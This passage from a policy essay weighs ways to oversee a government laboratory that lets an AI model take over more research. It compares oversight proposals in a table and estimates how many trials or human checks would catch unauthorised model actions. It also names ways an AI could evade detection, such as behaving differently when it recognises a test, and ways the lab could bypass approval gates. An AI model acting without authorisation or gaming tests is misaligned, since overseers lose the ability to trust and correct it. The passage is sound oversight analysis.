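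Gradual change is a separate problem, because the director may never need to make a request. Suppose the model chooses 20 per cent of experiments in January and its share grows by three percentage points a month. The share would pass half in December without anyone having decided that it should. The threshold in the table would require the laboratory to stop and ask in May, when the share reached 32 per cent.

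The laboratory could also bypass a gate by buying a commercial model. While the laboratory waits for approval, a company may release a model that already does the research the gate was meant to control, and the laboratory could argue that buying it was not an escalation. To prevent this, the triggers would have to apply to every model the laboratory uses, including newly installed ones. Officials would also need to test commercial models before agencies asked for them, and CAISI's monitoring could help with that.

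### What would happen to the director's request?

The proposals would treat the laboratory very differently.

| Proposal | Who learns of the request | Who must agree | What evidence they see | What follows a refusal or objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks's reporting rules, if they copied covert action law | The committees named in the statute | The president | A written finding and any records the committees demand | The president can stop the work; committees can only object or seek to cut its money |
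| Congressional National Security Council | Committee leaders, if one of them already knows | Nobody | Whatever the committees already have | Leaders can seek matching limits in defence and intelligence laws |
| Select or joint committee on AI | Its members, if it gets access to special access programmes | Nobody, unless a new law requires consent | Briefings, and records it can obtain by subpoena | The committee can hold hearings and propose a law |
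| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | CAISI, if the law reaches classified work | Nobody | Trends in what models can do | The bill's monitoring gives nobody a power to refuse |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The new department, if the law covers government projects | The department, once the pause ends | Compliance with its safety rules | The work is illegal, and people who recklessly continue could face prison |
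| A single national AGI project | The project's leaders and anyone Congress adds | The project's leaders, unless Congress adds gates | Not specified | Not specified |
| Coup safeguards | Several independent groups | More than one person | Logs and audits for secret loyalties | Other overseers know enough to object |
| Staged escalation | Reviewers outside the laboratory | A named official outside the laboratory | Tests chosen before the request | The model keeps its current, smaller role |

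Only the superintelligence ban and staged escalation would clearly give a veto to someone outside the laboratory's chain of command. The ban has almost no chance of becoming law under Trump. The president could order the Pentagon to adopt staged escalation, but a later president could cancel the order. Congress could write the escalation gates into a defence act or make part of the laboratory's funding depend on them.

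Some of the weaker proposals would work better together. For example, a reporting law could require the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees about the request, and a congressional council could then connect it with what the intelligence committees know.

Whoever decides will need better evidence than a clean test report. If the laboratory runs 300 independent trials and the model never takes an unauthorised action, reviewers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. This follows from a common statistical rule that divides three by the number of trials. If 2,000 copies each make five important decisions a day, a rate just under that limit could mean up to about 100 unauthorised actions a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would require 30,000 clean trials, and even those would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently when it recognised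 a test.

Human checking has similar limits. If each of the 30 researchers can carefully check 20 decisions a day, they will see 600 of the 10,000, or 6 per cent. A random sample of that size has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a fault that appears in 50 decisions, but only a 6 per cent chance of including a fault that appears once. The laboratory's plan might therefore be acceptable for experiments whose mistakes people can reverse, but not for changes to the successor's safety training, where a single bad decision could matter.

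### After a refusal

A laboratory that is refused permission for a project could continue it by asking a contractor to do the same research, moving the model to another agency, or calling the work a small test. Parts of Total Information Awareness reportedly survived through moves of this kind. A refusal should therefore cover the activity wherever it takes place, including under a new name.

The reviewers would also need a way to enforce their decision. For example, an office outside the laboratory could withhold part of the computing power needed to train the successor until the reviewers approved. The director could appeal to the defence secretary or the president. If either overruled the reviewers, the committees would need to be told before training began and given the test results and the reviewers' reasons.

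### Speed, leaks and captured overseers

The laboratory would first object to the delay. A 30-day review, though short for a warship, would be long for a team that retrains its model every four weeks. Letting the model keep its existing role during the review would make the delay less disruptive, since 200 researchers could still use it to work on the successor. Reviewers could also have a deadline. If they missed it, the request should go to a more senior official, because automatic approval would give laboratories a reason to send reviewers more paperwork than they could read in time.

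Telling more people about a secret programme makes a leak more likely, but some of these proposals would add very few people. At most twelve legislators learn the details of a waived special access programme. A Congressional National Security Council would also have twelve members if it consisted of the chairs and ranking members of the armed services, intelligence and foreign affairs committees in both houses. Four people would be on both lists, so the council would add eight legislators, plus a few staff. A new committee with its own offices and experts would be a bigger risk. Overseers could reduce that risk by keeping model files and detailed attack plans inside the laboratory and giving most members only the test results and the proposed limits.

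Capture, in which overseers come to share the aims of the people they supervise, may be harder to prevent. A new AI committee could end up promoting the programmes it supervises, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Technical reviewers who hope to work for the laboratory or its suppliers later also have a personal reason to be lenient.

Congress could require reviewers to wait before taking such jobs, and could assign one team to argue for refusal. Neither measure would replace the scientists who might have raised the alarm. Before the change, 200 researchers could have told an inspector general that the director was hiding a bad result. Afterwards only 30 could, and all of them would depend on her to keep their jobs.
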